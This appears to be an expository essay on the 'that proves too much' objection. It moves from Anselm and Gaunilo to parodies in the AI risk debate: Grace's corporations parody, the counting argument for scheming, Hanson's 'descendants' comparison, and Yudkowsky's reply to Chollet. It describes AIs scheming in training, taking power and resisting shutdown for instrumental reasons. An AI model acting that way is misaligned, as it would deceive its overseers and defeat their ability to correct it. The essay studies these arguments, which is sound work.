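# Turning "that proves too much" against optimistic and sceptical arguments about AI

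## What it means to say that an argument proves too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false or implausible. People who argue that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results (risk proponents) use this objection against their critics, and the critics use it against the case for AI risk. For example, a critic might doubt that a very intelligent AI could take control from humans because intelligence does not confer power. Risk proponents reply that by this reasoning humans could not dominate chimpanzees, although humans do. Risk proponents reply in the same way to the claims that people can just switch a dangerous AI off and that a language model only predicts the next word.

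That case runs roughly as follows. Developers are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, persuasion and AI research. The training that shapes a system's aims does not reliably produce the aims developers intended. A capable system has a reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both usually help it achieve its aims, whatever they are. If it also outmatched the people trying to correct it, they might be unable to stop it, and the result could be a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Some risk proponents think this outcome is close to certain if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Others think only that it is likely enough to justify expensive precautions.

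### Gaunilo's island

The standard example of the objection comes from eleventh-century theology. Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove God's existence from the idea of God alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* gives the argument as follows. God is by definition a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. Even someone who denies that God exists understands this definition, so God exists at least as an idea. A being that also exists in reality is greater than one that exists only as an idea. If God were only an idea, people could conceive of something greater than the greatest being they can conceive of. That is a contradiction, so God exists in reality.

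Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, wrote *In Behalf of the Fool* in reply to Anselm's argument, and Anselm answered him. Their exchange contains most of the moves that people still make when they parody an argument or defend one from parody. Gaunilo imagined someone describing a lost island, richer than every inhabited country. The listener understands the description, so the island exists in his understanding. But it is more excellent to exist in reality too, so if the island existed only in the understanding, any real country would surpass it. The island must therefore exist in reality. Gaunilo wrote that he would take the speaker for a joker, or else wonder which of the two of them was the greater fool. Anselm's argument is the target argument, the one under attack. The island argument is a parody, an argument that follows the target's pattern but ends in an unacceptable conclusion.

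Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to the greatest conceivable being, and that if anyone could make it apply to something else, he would find that man his lost island, "not to be lost again". He also complained that Gaunilo had misquoted him. Gaunilo kept attacking a proof about a being greater than all other beings, but Anselm had written about a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater. The complaint has merit, because one can say without obvious contradiction that the greatest thing in existence might not have existed. A proof that starts from "greater than all others" therefore needs a further premise, as Anselm pointed out. The argument about Gaunilo's island needs one too, since the island is only better than all other lands.

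Modern versions of the parody repair this. Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, defines the island as one so great that nobody can conceive of a greater island, and sets the two arguments side by side, line for line. They have the same logical form, so a defender of Anselm has to find a premise that is true of God and false of the island. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one. If abundant fruit makes an island great, then for any island one can imagine another with more fruit, so "the greatest conceivable island" describes nothing coherent. Knowledge does have an upper limit, since nobody could know more than every truth, and on this view power and goodness have limits too. This is a good example of a relevant difference, a feature that separates the two cases and explains why the reasoning might hold in one and fail in the other.

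That reply does not settle the matter, because a parodist can look for a parody that avoids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* includes one about a being that is as great as anyone can conceive, except that it only ever creates some fixed number of universes. Such a being can have unlimited knowledge and power, so the point about fruit does not apply to it. By changing the number, a parodist can "prove" that any number of rival gods exist.

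### Three readings of the charge

Even if Gaunilo's parody works, it is unclear exactly what he has shown about Anselm's argument. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi found little on the subject later than nineteenth-century logic manuals, which treated the charge as a relative of reductio ad absurdum. Gilbart, for example, described in 1857 an argument that would also prove points neither disputant admits. Mizrahi thinks such accounts are incomplete and distinguishes three things an objector might mean by the charge.

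The objector may mean that a premise is false. Suppose that Anselm's argument is valid, so that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The island argument has the same form, so it is valid too. But its conclusion is false, so it must have a false premise. Mizrahi infers that Anselm's argument has one as well.

Or the objector may mean that the form is invalid. Suppose this time that Anselm's premises are true. Then so are the premises of the island argument. But its conclusion is false, and no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The island argument is therefore invalid, and so is Anselm's, which has the same form.

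Mizrahi's other reading is that the argument's support for its conclusion is inconclusive. This reading suits arguments that offer some reason for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, as most arguments about AI do. The target gives a non-conclusive reason to believe its conclusion, and the parody gives the same kind of reason to believe something implausible, so the target's support is inconclusive. Put that way, the reading adds almost nothing, because anyone who offers a non-conclusive argument has already conceded this. Mizrahi usefully adds that the parody is a defeater, meaning a reason to trust the target less than before, but the three-way scheme can't determine how much less.

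A false premise in the parody also doesn't by itself show that the target has one. "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" has the same valid form as "All mammals lay eggs; whales are mammals; so whales lay eggs". The second argument has a false premise, but nobody concludes that the first does. The inference from parody to target works only if the corresponding premises are either both true or both false. The reading on which the form is invalid relies on the same assumption when it takes the truth of Anselm's premises to carry over to the island's. A shared form is therefore never enough to refute an argument's premises, and looking for relevant differences between the two arguments is part of the objection.

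### Refutation by parallel argument

The two arguments may not need to share a form either. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) treats the method as an argument by analogy that compares arguments. On this account, two arguments are parallel when each element that makes the parody succeed or fail has a counterpart in the target, standing in the same relation to the rest. Suppose someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about which ones there are. An opponent answers that people also disagree about the exact height of mountains, and that this is no reason to think mountains have no height. Both arguments infer from disagreement that something does not exist, and the inference about mountains is plainly bad. Juthe expects the rejoinder that the cases differ in a relevant way, because people can measure a mountain independently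 of each other but cannot do this with a principle. The debate would then continue over this claimed difference.

Juthe's main evidence that form is not what matters is a parody by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Its target is an argument for God that Henry Sidgwick stated without endorsing. The premises are that what I have most reason to do is always what best secures my own happiness, that it is also always what morality requires, and that without a moral government of the universe my happiness and morality would sometimes conflict. The conclusion is that there is such a government. Mackie imagined a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or perish. It must not perish, and it must not withdraw, because this would let down its allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. He might be right, but his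 reasoning is hopeless, since he cannot work out where the enemy is from what he ought to do. Sidgwick's argument has the same defect, although its premises look acceptable and its form looks valid. Juthe infers that the target must have a false premise somewhere, and that the parody refutes the argument even if nobody ever identifies that premise. This broader account suits the AI debate better than Mizrahi's two stricter readings, since hardly anyone in that debate argues in strict logical form.

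The method refutes an argument, but Juthe insists that the argument's thesis may still be true. For example, there may be no moral principles even though disagreement is a poor reason to think so. The refutation is stronger when it is clearer that the two arguments are parallel, that the parody's premises are true, and that its conclusion is false.

Juthe argues that in a live debate, whether the parody's conclusion counts as clearly false depends on what the opponent already believes. Suppose someone wants marijuana legalised because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. A critic replies that driving without a seat belt should then be legal too, because it is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. This reply works against someone who supports seat-belt laws, but not against a libertarian who opposes them. A supporter of seat-belt laws who keeps the marijuana argument and rejects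 the parody, with no relevant difference to point to, has not strictly contradicted himself, but Juthe calls him "inconsequent" because he judges like cases differently.

### Five tests

This reference draws five tests of a parody from Mizrahi, Juthe and the quarrel over the island. None of these writers lists the tests in this way. Later sections apply them to both critics and risk proponents.

1. The parody uses the premise that the target's holders assert, at the strength at which they assert it. Anselm's complaint about misquotation was an appeal to this test.
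2. The parody makes the same inferential step. The wording and the logical form may differ, as they do with Mackie's general, provided that the move from premises to conclusion relies on the same support.
3. The target's holder agrees that the parody's conclusion is false. It is not enough that the parodist finds it absurd.
4. No relevant difference separates the two cases. Any two cases differ somehow, so a defender who claims a relevant difference has to explain why the reasoning holds on one side of it and fails on the other.
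5. The parodist claims no more from the parody than it shows. A good parody removes an argument for a conclusion, and does not prove the opposite conclusion.

A parody can pass some of these tests clearly and others only in part, as Juthe's remarks about degrees of strength would suggest. The last test is a little different in kind because it concerns how someone uses the parody afterwards. Gaunilo passed it because he was a monk who believed in God and wanted better reasons for that belief.

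### Universal and qualified claims

The words "at the strength at which they assert it" matter more than they may seem to. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, praised the objection in his 2013 Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much*, and a reader posed a puzzle in the comments. A father tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that this proves too much, because Martin Luther King was a criminal and would not have been a bad influence. One commenter judged her reply valid because the father's accusation was too general. Another, Eric Rall, defended the father on statistical grounds. Criminals are presumably more likely than people in general to be bad influences, so a criminal record is evidence, though not conclusive.

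The two commenters were assessing different claims. One counterexample refutes the universal claim that every criminal is a bad influence, but it doesn't refute the qualified claim that criminals are more likely than other people to be bad influences. Rall gave no figures, so the ones below, which describe a thousand young men, are invented for illustration.

| | Bad influence | Not a bad influence | Total |
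|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| No record | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Before the father knows anything about the boyfriend, the chance that he is a bad influence is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A record turns up for 30% of the bad influences (30 of 100) and 5% of the others (45 of 900), so it is six times as common among the bad influences. This ratio of six is called the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by six gives odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The table gives the same answer, since 30 of the 75 men with records are bad influences.

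Counting King as one more harmless man with a record refutes the universal claim, but the other 45 had already refuted it. The likelihood ratio falls only from 6 to about 5.9, and the probability from 40% to 39.5%. To show that a record is no evidence of harm, the daughter would need more than one case. She would have to show that records are as common among harmless men as among harmful ones, which in this population would mean 270 harmless men with records instead of the 45 in the table.

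The qualified claim supports only a weaker conclusion, however. The father began by saying that the boyfriend *is* a bad influence, but his figures now give a 40% chance of that, which may justify worry and some questions but not his original statement. Rall also suggested a better revision, which is to say which crimes the boyfriend committed and why. King broke unjust laws in protest, which is different from robbing liquor stores. Suppose that 15 of the 45 harmless offenders broke the law in protest and that none of the 30 harmful ones did. Half of the remaining 60 offenders are bad influences, so the narrower claim is stronger evidence, and King is no longer an exception to it.

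Red spots and a fever are a reason to suspect measles, and Juthe similarly points out that a patient who has both without measles does not refute the doctor who suspected it. A parody can still succeed against this sort of reasoning, but it has to show that the evidence is weak in general. The same holds for claims about AI. If a critic says that intelligence never brings power, a single counterexample refutes the claim. Saying that it often fails to bring power avoids this problem but supports only a weaker conclusion about how safe AI will be.

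### Complaints against the method

Alexander liked the objection because it is quick. A debater can win with a bad argument if the opponent doesn't have time to disprove it, but a parody can defeat the argument in seconds. Several of his readers distrusted the method largely because it is so quick.

A commenter called Gilbert observed that every charge of proving too much relies on an analogy, and that anyone who rejects the analogy will see the charge as a disguised way of begging the question. Gilbert applied this to an example from Wikipedia's article on proving too much. Someone says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and an opponent replies that marriage must then be wrong, because domestic violence exists. Gilbert answered that treating persons as objects is the point of slavery but an abuse in marriage. This is a fair objection to the parody, but it does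 not show that parodies in general beg the question, because people can argue about whether an analogy holds. In this case the argument produced a better premise than the original one. Another commenter, Faul Sname, said of the same example that slavery was wrong because slaves could not get away from a place where someone might beat them.

The complaint has more force than a parody against stubborn opponents. Juthe concedes that in a heated debate a person can answer any parody with "that's not the same thing", since two different cases always differ in some way. Juthe's example is a Swedish newspaper editorial about government surveillance of the internet, which asked readers why they lock the door when they use the toilet. If this is treated as a parody, a supporter of surveillance can reply that using the toilet is not like browsing. But the locked door is also a counterexample to the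 generalisation that people with nothing to hide should not mind being watched, so the supporter has to state a new principle that allows for it. The fourth test likewise requires an explanation along with the difference.

A commenter named komponisto found the method uncharitable, writing that it often feels like an attempt to embarrass someone for a loose formulation instead of understanding the argument. The honest reply is often a subtle distinction, which an audience will take for an excuse. Juthe cites experimental work from 1998 by Bryan Whaley, on how audiences respond to rebuttals by analogy, that gives this worry some support. One version of a passage about whaling ended by comparing the case against all whale hunting to refusing to eat any pork because one breed of pig was dying out. Another version said only that the argument ignored the whales that were not under threat. Audiences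 judged the communicator who used the analogy to be less ethical and less competent. The comparison with pork may still be logically sound, but the result matters to a parodist who wants to change minds.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a broader version of the charity complaint. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fallacy Fallacy* in February 2026, he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere and applied labels instead of engaging with the substance. Boudry gave up the assignment and came to think that strong and weak arguments lie on a continuum that no rigid scheme can capture. "That proves too much" can become such a label. The remedy is to parody the claim as its holders make it and, if that claim is qualified, to ask how much the parody weakens it.

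A parody does not locate the flaw in an argument, and this limits what it can do. Speaks calls it "a bit unsatisfying" to know that Anselm's argument must go wrong somewhere without knowing where. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell remarked that it is much easier to be persuaded that ontological arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on Gwern.net, quotes a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* between countering an argument and invalidating it. To counter an argument is to give another argument for the opposite conclusion. To invalidate it is to show that one of its steps does not follow or that a premise is false. Drescher holds that a firm rebuttal of a false conclusion needs both. A parody does neither, because it offers no argument for the opposite conclusion and shows that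 some step or premise fails without showing which. It can still be a good enough reason to stop relying on the argument while the search for the flaw continues.

The last complaint is that someone who holds the target argument may accept the unwelcome conclusion. *Modus ponens* is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"; *modus tollens* is the inference from "not B" and "if A then B" to "not A". Both are valid, so logic alone does not determine which to use. In a real case that Juthe discusses, Harry Gensler argued that a consistent person who thinks abortion normally permissible must consent to the idea of having been aborted, which people do not. Bryan Wilson replied that the same reasoning condemns contraception, because people do not consent to the idea of their conception having been prevented either. A reader who already thinks contraception wrong can accept this and keep Gensler's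 argument. Such a parody fails the third test for that reader, though it may succeed for nearly everyone else.

Accepting the conclusion can also be a way to avoid ever losing an argument, and *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that the freedom to choose between the two inferences can become a licence for fanaticism. Whether the choice is reasonable depends on what else one has to give up. The essay takes an example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients had a fraction or a whole number as a solution, then *x*² = 2 would have one, and some whole number would be both even and odd. If every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind, then *x*² = −1 has one, and some number is neither positive nor negative nor zero. The two conclusions sound equally absurd, but mathematicians took the first as a refutation of its premise and the second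 as the discovery of a new kind of number, *i*. A whole number that is both even and odd contradicts arithmetic, whereas accepting *i* requires giving up only the assumption that every number is positive, negative or zero, which mathematicians found they could do without.

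## The critics' parodies of the case for AI risk

Critics have parodied both the whole case for AI risk and parts of it. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, applies the whole case to corporations. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parody the argument that training will tend to produce AIs that only pretend to share our aims. The economist Robin Hanson compares fear of AIs whose values differ from ours with fear of our own descendants. How well each parody does on the five tests depends heavily on which version of the risk argument it targets.

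### Corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the case as she had heard it in many conversations, listed the gaps she saw, and then rewrote it with corporations in place of AI systems. In outline, the two arguments are:

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful. | Corporations pursue goals, for the same reason. |
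| Bad goals | Almost any goal gives a reason to seek control, and nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right one. | The same is true of a corporation. One that only maximises revenue might serve its owners for a while and then harm society. |
| Power | Systems more capable than any person could take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating resources. | Corporations are more capable than any person, so they could do this too. |
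| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad. | The future will very likely be bad. |

Grace thinks the second argument points to real problems, but that people do not generally consider them existential threats. Large firms seek power and have goals that only partly overlap with the public's, and so far people and other organisations have kept the resulting problems more or less under control.

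The parody about corporations keeps most of the original premises. Grace defines a superhuman AI as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large firm easily meets that standard. She admits that a couple of pieces do not carry over. The one that matters is the claim that machine learning tends to produce goals other than the ones developers trained for, which does not apply to corporations because they are not made by machine learning. Someone who rests the case mainly on that claim can fairly object that the parody leaves it out.

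Grace also anticipated the obvious replies that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, that they may not be intelligent enough to take over, and that they may not pursue one goal consistently enough. She answers that the case for AI risk would then have to mention these features and show that AI lacks them.

The best of the three replies is that firms are made of people. A corporate plan to harm everybody would depend on employees who would also be harmed, and they could refuse, resign or tell the police. A firm also gains ability mainly by hiring. Each recruit has their own interests, coordination gets harder as the firm grows, and the firm cannot copy its best engineer. A developer can run many copies of an AI system, so risk proponents expect the combined ability of such systems to keep growing until it exceeds humanity's. The reasoning might therefore fail for firms and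 hold for AI. For now the difference is partly one of degree, because AI systems also depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to act. The difference would disappear if a company replaced its staff with copies of an AI model, because no employees would be left to refuse.

The reply about coherence is harder for someone arguing for AI risk to use. Grace argues in the same essay that no physical system can perfectly maximise a single measure of value, because the computation is intractable. She adds that customers may prefer AI systems that do a job without searching for strange new ways to do it. If incoherence keeps corporations safe, it might keep those AIs safe too.

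How much the extra premises weaken the case depends on whether any one of the three features is enough to restrain a firm or all three are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 80% confident that a powerful AI would lack each feature, and treats the three as independent. If one feature is enough, an AI is dangerous only if it lacks all three, which has a probability of about 51%. If all three are needed, an AI that lacks even one is dangerous, and the probability is about 99%. Grace herself considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

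Some readers accept much of the parody's conclusion. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Grace should have looked at the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. No government has ever ruled everybody or lasted forever, but the post's author thinks it plausible, though not probable, that technology could change this. In the comments, the author imagines a sister Earth with no organisation larger than a family, whose people ask us whether larger ones would be safe, and suggests that it would be a mistake to tell them only about our experience with corporations.

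The post also suggests that corporations have a fairly good record partly because governments restrain them. For example, no government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons. An AI system that outmatched governments would face no comparable restraint.

Grace's parody therefore succeeds against the claim that any goal-directed system will take over if it is more capable than a person and has somewhat different goals. The version in the previous section also requires that the system outmatch the people trying to correct it. No corporation has outmatched the rest of humanity, so the parody does not refute this version. However, this version needs a separate argument that AI will reach that level before people learn to control it.

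### Counting the ways to scheme

A scheming AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other aims once it has more power. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the reasons to expect such AIs, including a "counting argument". If an AI understands that its developers will alter it for behaving badly, good behaviour in training helps it whether it ultimately wants to make paperclips or to prove theorems. The counting argument starts from the great many goals that are therefore compatible with perfect performance in training.

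1. An AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals and still get high reward.
3. In this sense, more of the possible AIs that get high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the same pattern in a parody argument that neural networks will always overfit, memorising their training data and failing on anything new.

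1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data.
3. In this sense, more of the possible networks that fit the training data overfit than generalise.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a network that overfits.

The conclusion that trained networks will fail to generalise is plainly false. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The training data contained only 992 pairs. Among the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to pairs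 they have not seen. Networks that generalise badly are also possible. Researchers have made them deliberately, by rewarding a network for failing on held-out data, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training produces.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post that shares some of their doubts, explains this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the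 chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats all its possibilities equally. Similarly, a count of goals gives no probability until someone specifies how training selects among them.

People disagree about whether anyone holds the argument in this crude form. Carlsmith does not rely on it. *Scheming AIs* points out that if training favours one whole class of models, it is unclear why the number of models in each class should matter. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy counting argument", which says that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason to dismiss it. He calls this "unprincipled and informal". Other risk proponents have made stronger statements. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares their reasoning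 to creationist calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance, and quotes a claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The parody is fair to people who infer this from the number of possible goals alone.

The main reply, which Steven Byrnes made in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post by building on a point of Evan Hubinger's, is that both counts need weights. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, and more programs produce a simple behaviour because it leaves more of each program free to vary. Suppose that every program is a string of 20,000 bits and that a program for addition needs 1,000 of them (an invented figure). The other 19,000 bits can take any value, so about 2^19,000 strings add correctly. A program that memorises 992 sums has to store them at about 14 bits each,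 or roughly 14,000 bits in total. That leaves at most 6,000 bits to determine what it does with every other pair, so at most 2^6,000 strings memorise. Programs that add correctly therefore vastly outnumber programs that memorise, which reverses the third step of the parody.

The same weighting does not obviously eliminate schemers. A memorising program has to store the training answers, but a schemer can work them out from its aim of looking trustworthy, whatever its goal is. This is a relevant difference between the parody and its target. Byrnes observes that "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits come next is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Scheming does require long-term planning, and extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the story the AI is telling. Byrnes accepts that the extra computation is evidence against scheming, though perhaps very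 slight. He thinks that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed it can plan long-term.

Another commenter doubted that training goes wrong as easily as this suggests. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video-game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes's answer is that such an AI is far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI capable of scheming would behave.

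There is experimental support for weighting. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what would happen if someone chose a network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) at random and kept only networks that classified every training image correctly. On handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%, their basic network gave these results:

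| Training images | Random choice: accuracy on new images | Gradient descent: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. It did better at every size, but with 600 images even the random choice generalised well. The networks were small and each parameter could take only two values, so the figures may not carry over to large models. Belrose's later work supports the same conclusion. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that a network deliberately trained to generalise badly occupied a smaller region of parameter space than a normal one, so a random choice of parameters would hit it less often. The argument about scheming depends on how much of the space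 schemers would occupy, which neither team measured.

Some risk proponents, including a commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, argue that friendly goals will be rare under almost any weighting that does not build them in. The post's author replied with a new parody: of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because it is not hard for a selection process to favour legs. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a training process that reliably favours leaving people alive, and we cannot find out by counting goals.

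Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody cannot support that number, since it only removes a reason to expect scheming. They also offer some reasons not to expect it. For example, training tends to produce functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. The estimate therefore depends on those reasons, which their post sketches briefly.

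The parody refutes the strict counting argument, along with any claim that aligned AI is vanishingly unlikely just because the space of goals is large. It is less effective against Carlsmith's hazy version, because a worry can deserve substantial weight and still turn out to be mostly mistaken. Overfitting was such a worry before anyone had trained large networks, and a popular 2006 textbook illustrated it with curves that pass through every data point and go badly wrong elsewhere. The parody would not apply to an argument that identifies a particular bias in training and shows that it favours schemers.

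### Descendants

Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, targets the fear that AIs will have values unlike ours and enough power to act on them. He asks readers to forget about AI and assume that human cultures can differ enormously, that they have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On these assumptions, our descendants will soon have very different values. If the change comes quickly enough, they will be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, had already argued that faster change creates more conflict between generations whose lives overlap.

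Hanson asks why people conclude that they should keep AI under permanent control when most do not conclude this about their grandchildren. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he adds a shorter parody, which argues that nobody should leave Earth because space is bigger, space people will eventually dominate, and they might even kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks the mistake is to take sides against one kind of descendant before it exists. He counts AIs as descendants because they will inherit human culture, including laughter, law and markets.

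Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the reasoning in three steps. First, people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither expectation is correct. Third, the extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends almost entirely on the second step, where any relevant difference between AIs and future humans would have to appear.

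Hanson lists three differences between AIs and human descendants. AIs are made of "metal and math" instead of flesh, the feared change is much faster, and a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first matters and finds the second implausible. A reader commented that the list does not highlight the prospect that all humans die. Hanson did add a note on killing, in which he says that anyone who thinks AIs will be far less aligned than descendants must believe that human descendants are far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if culture changes much faster. He asks readers how sure they are of that.

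One possible answer is biological. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz retells an exchange in which Grace suggests that an AI could have any values at all, whereas humans could not, perhaps because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answers that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be. The cultures anthropologists have studied do vary in this way, but they all consisted of people with human brains, so their variety does not show that human values are as unconstrained as an AI's might be. Young people also have an incentive to uphold the rules that protect the old, because they expect to grow old themselves. An AI would not have this incentive, since dispossessing humans would not set a precedent for how it is treated in old age.

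Carlsmith's reply concerns the AI side of the comparison. Hanson expects AIs to behave roughly as humans do because developers will design them to fit human social roles, and because laws and incentives will constrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours. He also doubts that laws would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power. A commenter on his essay defended Hanson by saying that AIs may not unite against humans. Intelligent people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they do not think of themselves as one side. This weakens scenarios in which all AIs act as a single agent. Another reader objected that this defence assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned.

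Carlsmith concedes much more about values. If Hanson is right that human values will drift, even without AI, until the future contains nothing we would recognise as good after careful thought, then someone who cares about the future has a reason to influence the values of future humans too. The parody's conclusion is then no longer clearly absurd. Hanson can reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks it matters more whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values, and if he is right, the Greeks might have had good grounds, by their own standards, to interfere. Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling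 what future people value, and he thinks we should feel the same discomfort about plans to control the values of AIs.

Hanson's diagnosis that AI fear is mostly fear of the future does not follow from the parody, since people can have good reasons for a fear that also has a bad cause. His comparison works best against risk proponents who object to any future whose values differ from theirs but worry only about AI. It is weak against the fear that AIs will kill or forcibly disempower people alive today. Someone with that fear can accept strange descendants and still ask for evidence that AIs will not use force.

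## Arguments that would also rule out human intelligence

Risk proponents parody their critics in turn. They can respond to almost any argument that AI could never match or surpass people by asking why the same argument does not show that humans are impossible, or that they could never have become far more capable than chimpanzees. This question should work best against claims of impossibility, because a single counterexample refutes them.

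### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic people warning about AI risk, used the question repeatedly in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, had written an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good described in 1965 how such an explosion could happen. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but the copy reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation is titled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. A single counterexample weakens a claim of implausibility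 much less than a claim of impossibility.

Chollet's main thesis is that intelligence is situational. A human brain is adapted to the problem of being human, as an octopus's brain is to the problem of being an octopus, and neither can do much without a suitable body, environment and upbringing. Children who grow up in the wild, for example, never acquire language. Chollet infers that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up only the conveyor belt. He adds that most human intelligence resides in the books, tools and institutions of civilisation. He expects that civilisation will eventually build superhuman AI, but that no single AI will build something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

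Yudkowsky answers several of Chollet's premises with the same comparison:

| Chollet's premise | Yudkowsky's counter-parody |
|---|---|
| A mind depends on its body, its environment and the culture around it. | That is true of chimpanzees, and humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. |
| A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. | Then humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees. |
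| The cleverest people do not achieve proportionally exceptional things. | The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, so no human can walk on the Moon. |
| Software is one cog in an economy that limits its usefulness. | A chimpanzee is one cog in an ecology, so no ape could ever outgrow the food supply that this ecology provides. |

The reply about coordination works well because human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and work better, even though coordination gets harder with size. A system of *n* parts can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that increases in brain size brought increasing returns during that period. Chollet can still hold that the difficulty of coordination eventually outweighs the benefits of size, but he would have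 to estimate where this happens. The comparison with chimpanzees gives no reason to put that point just above the human level.

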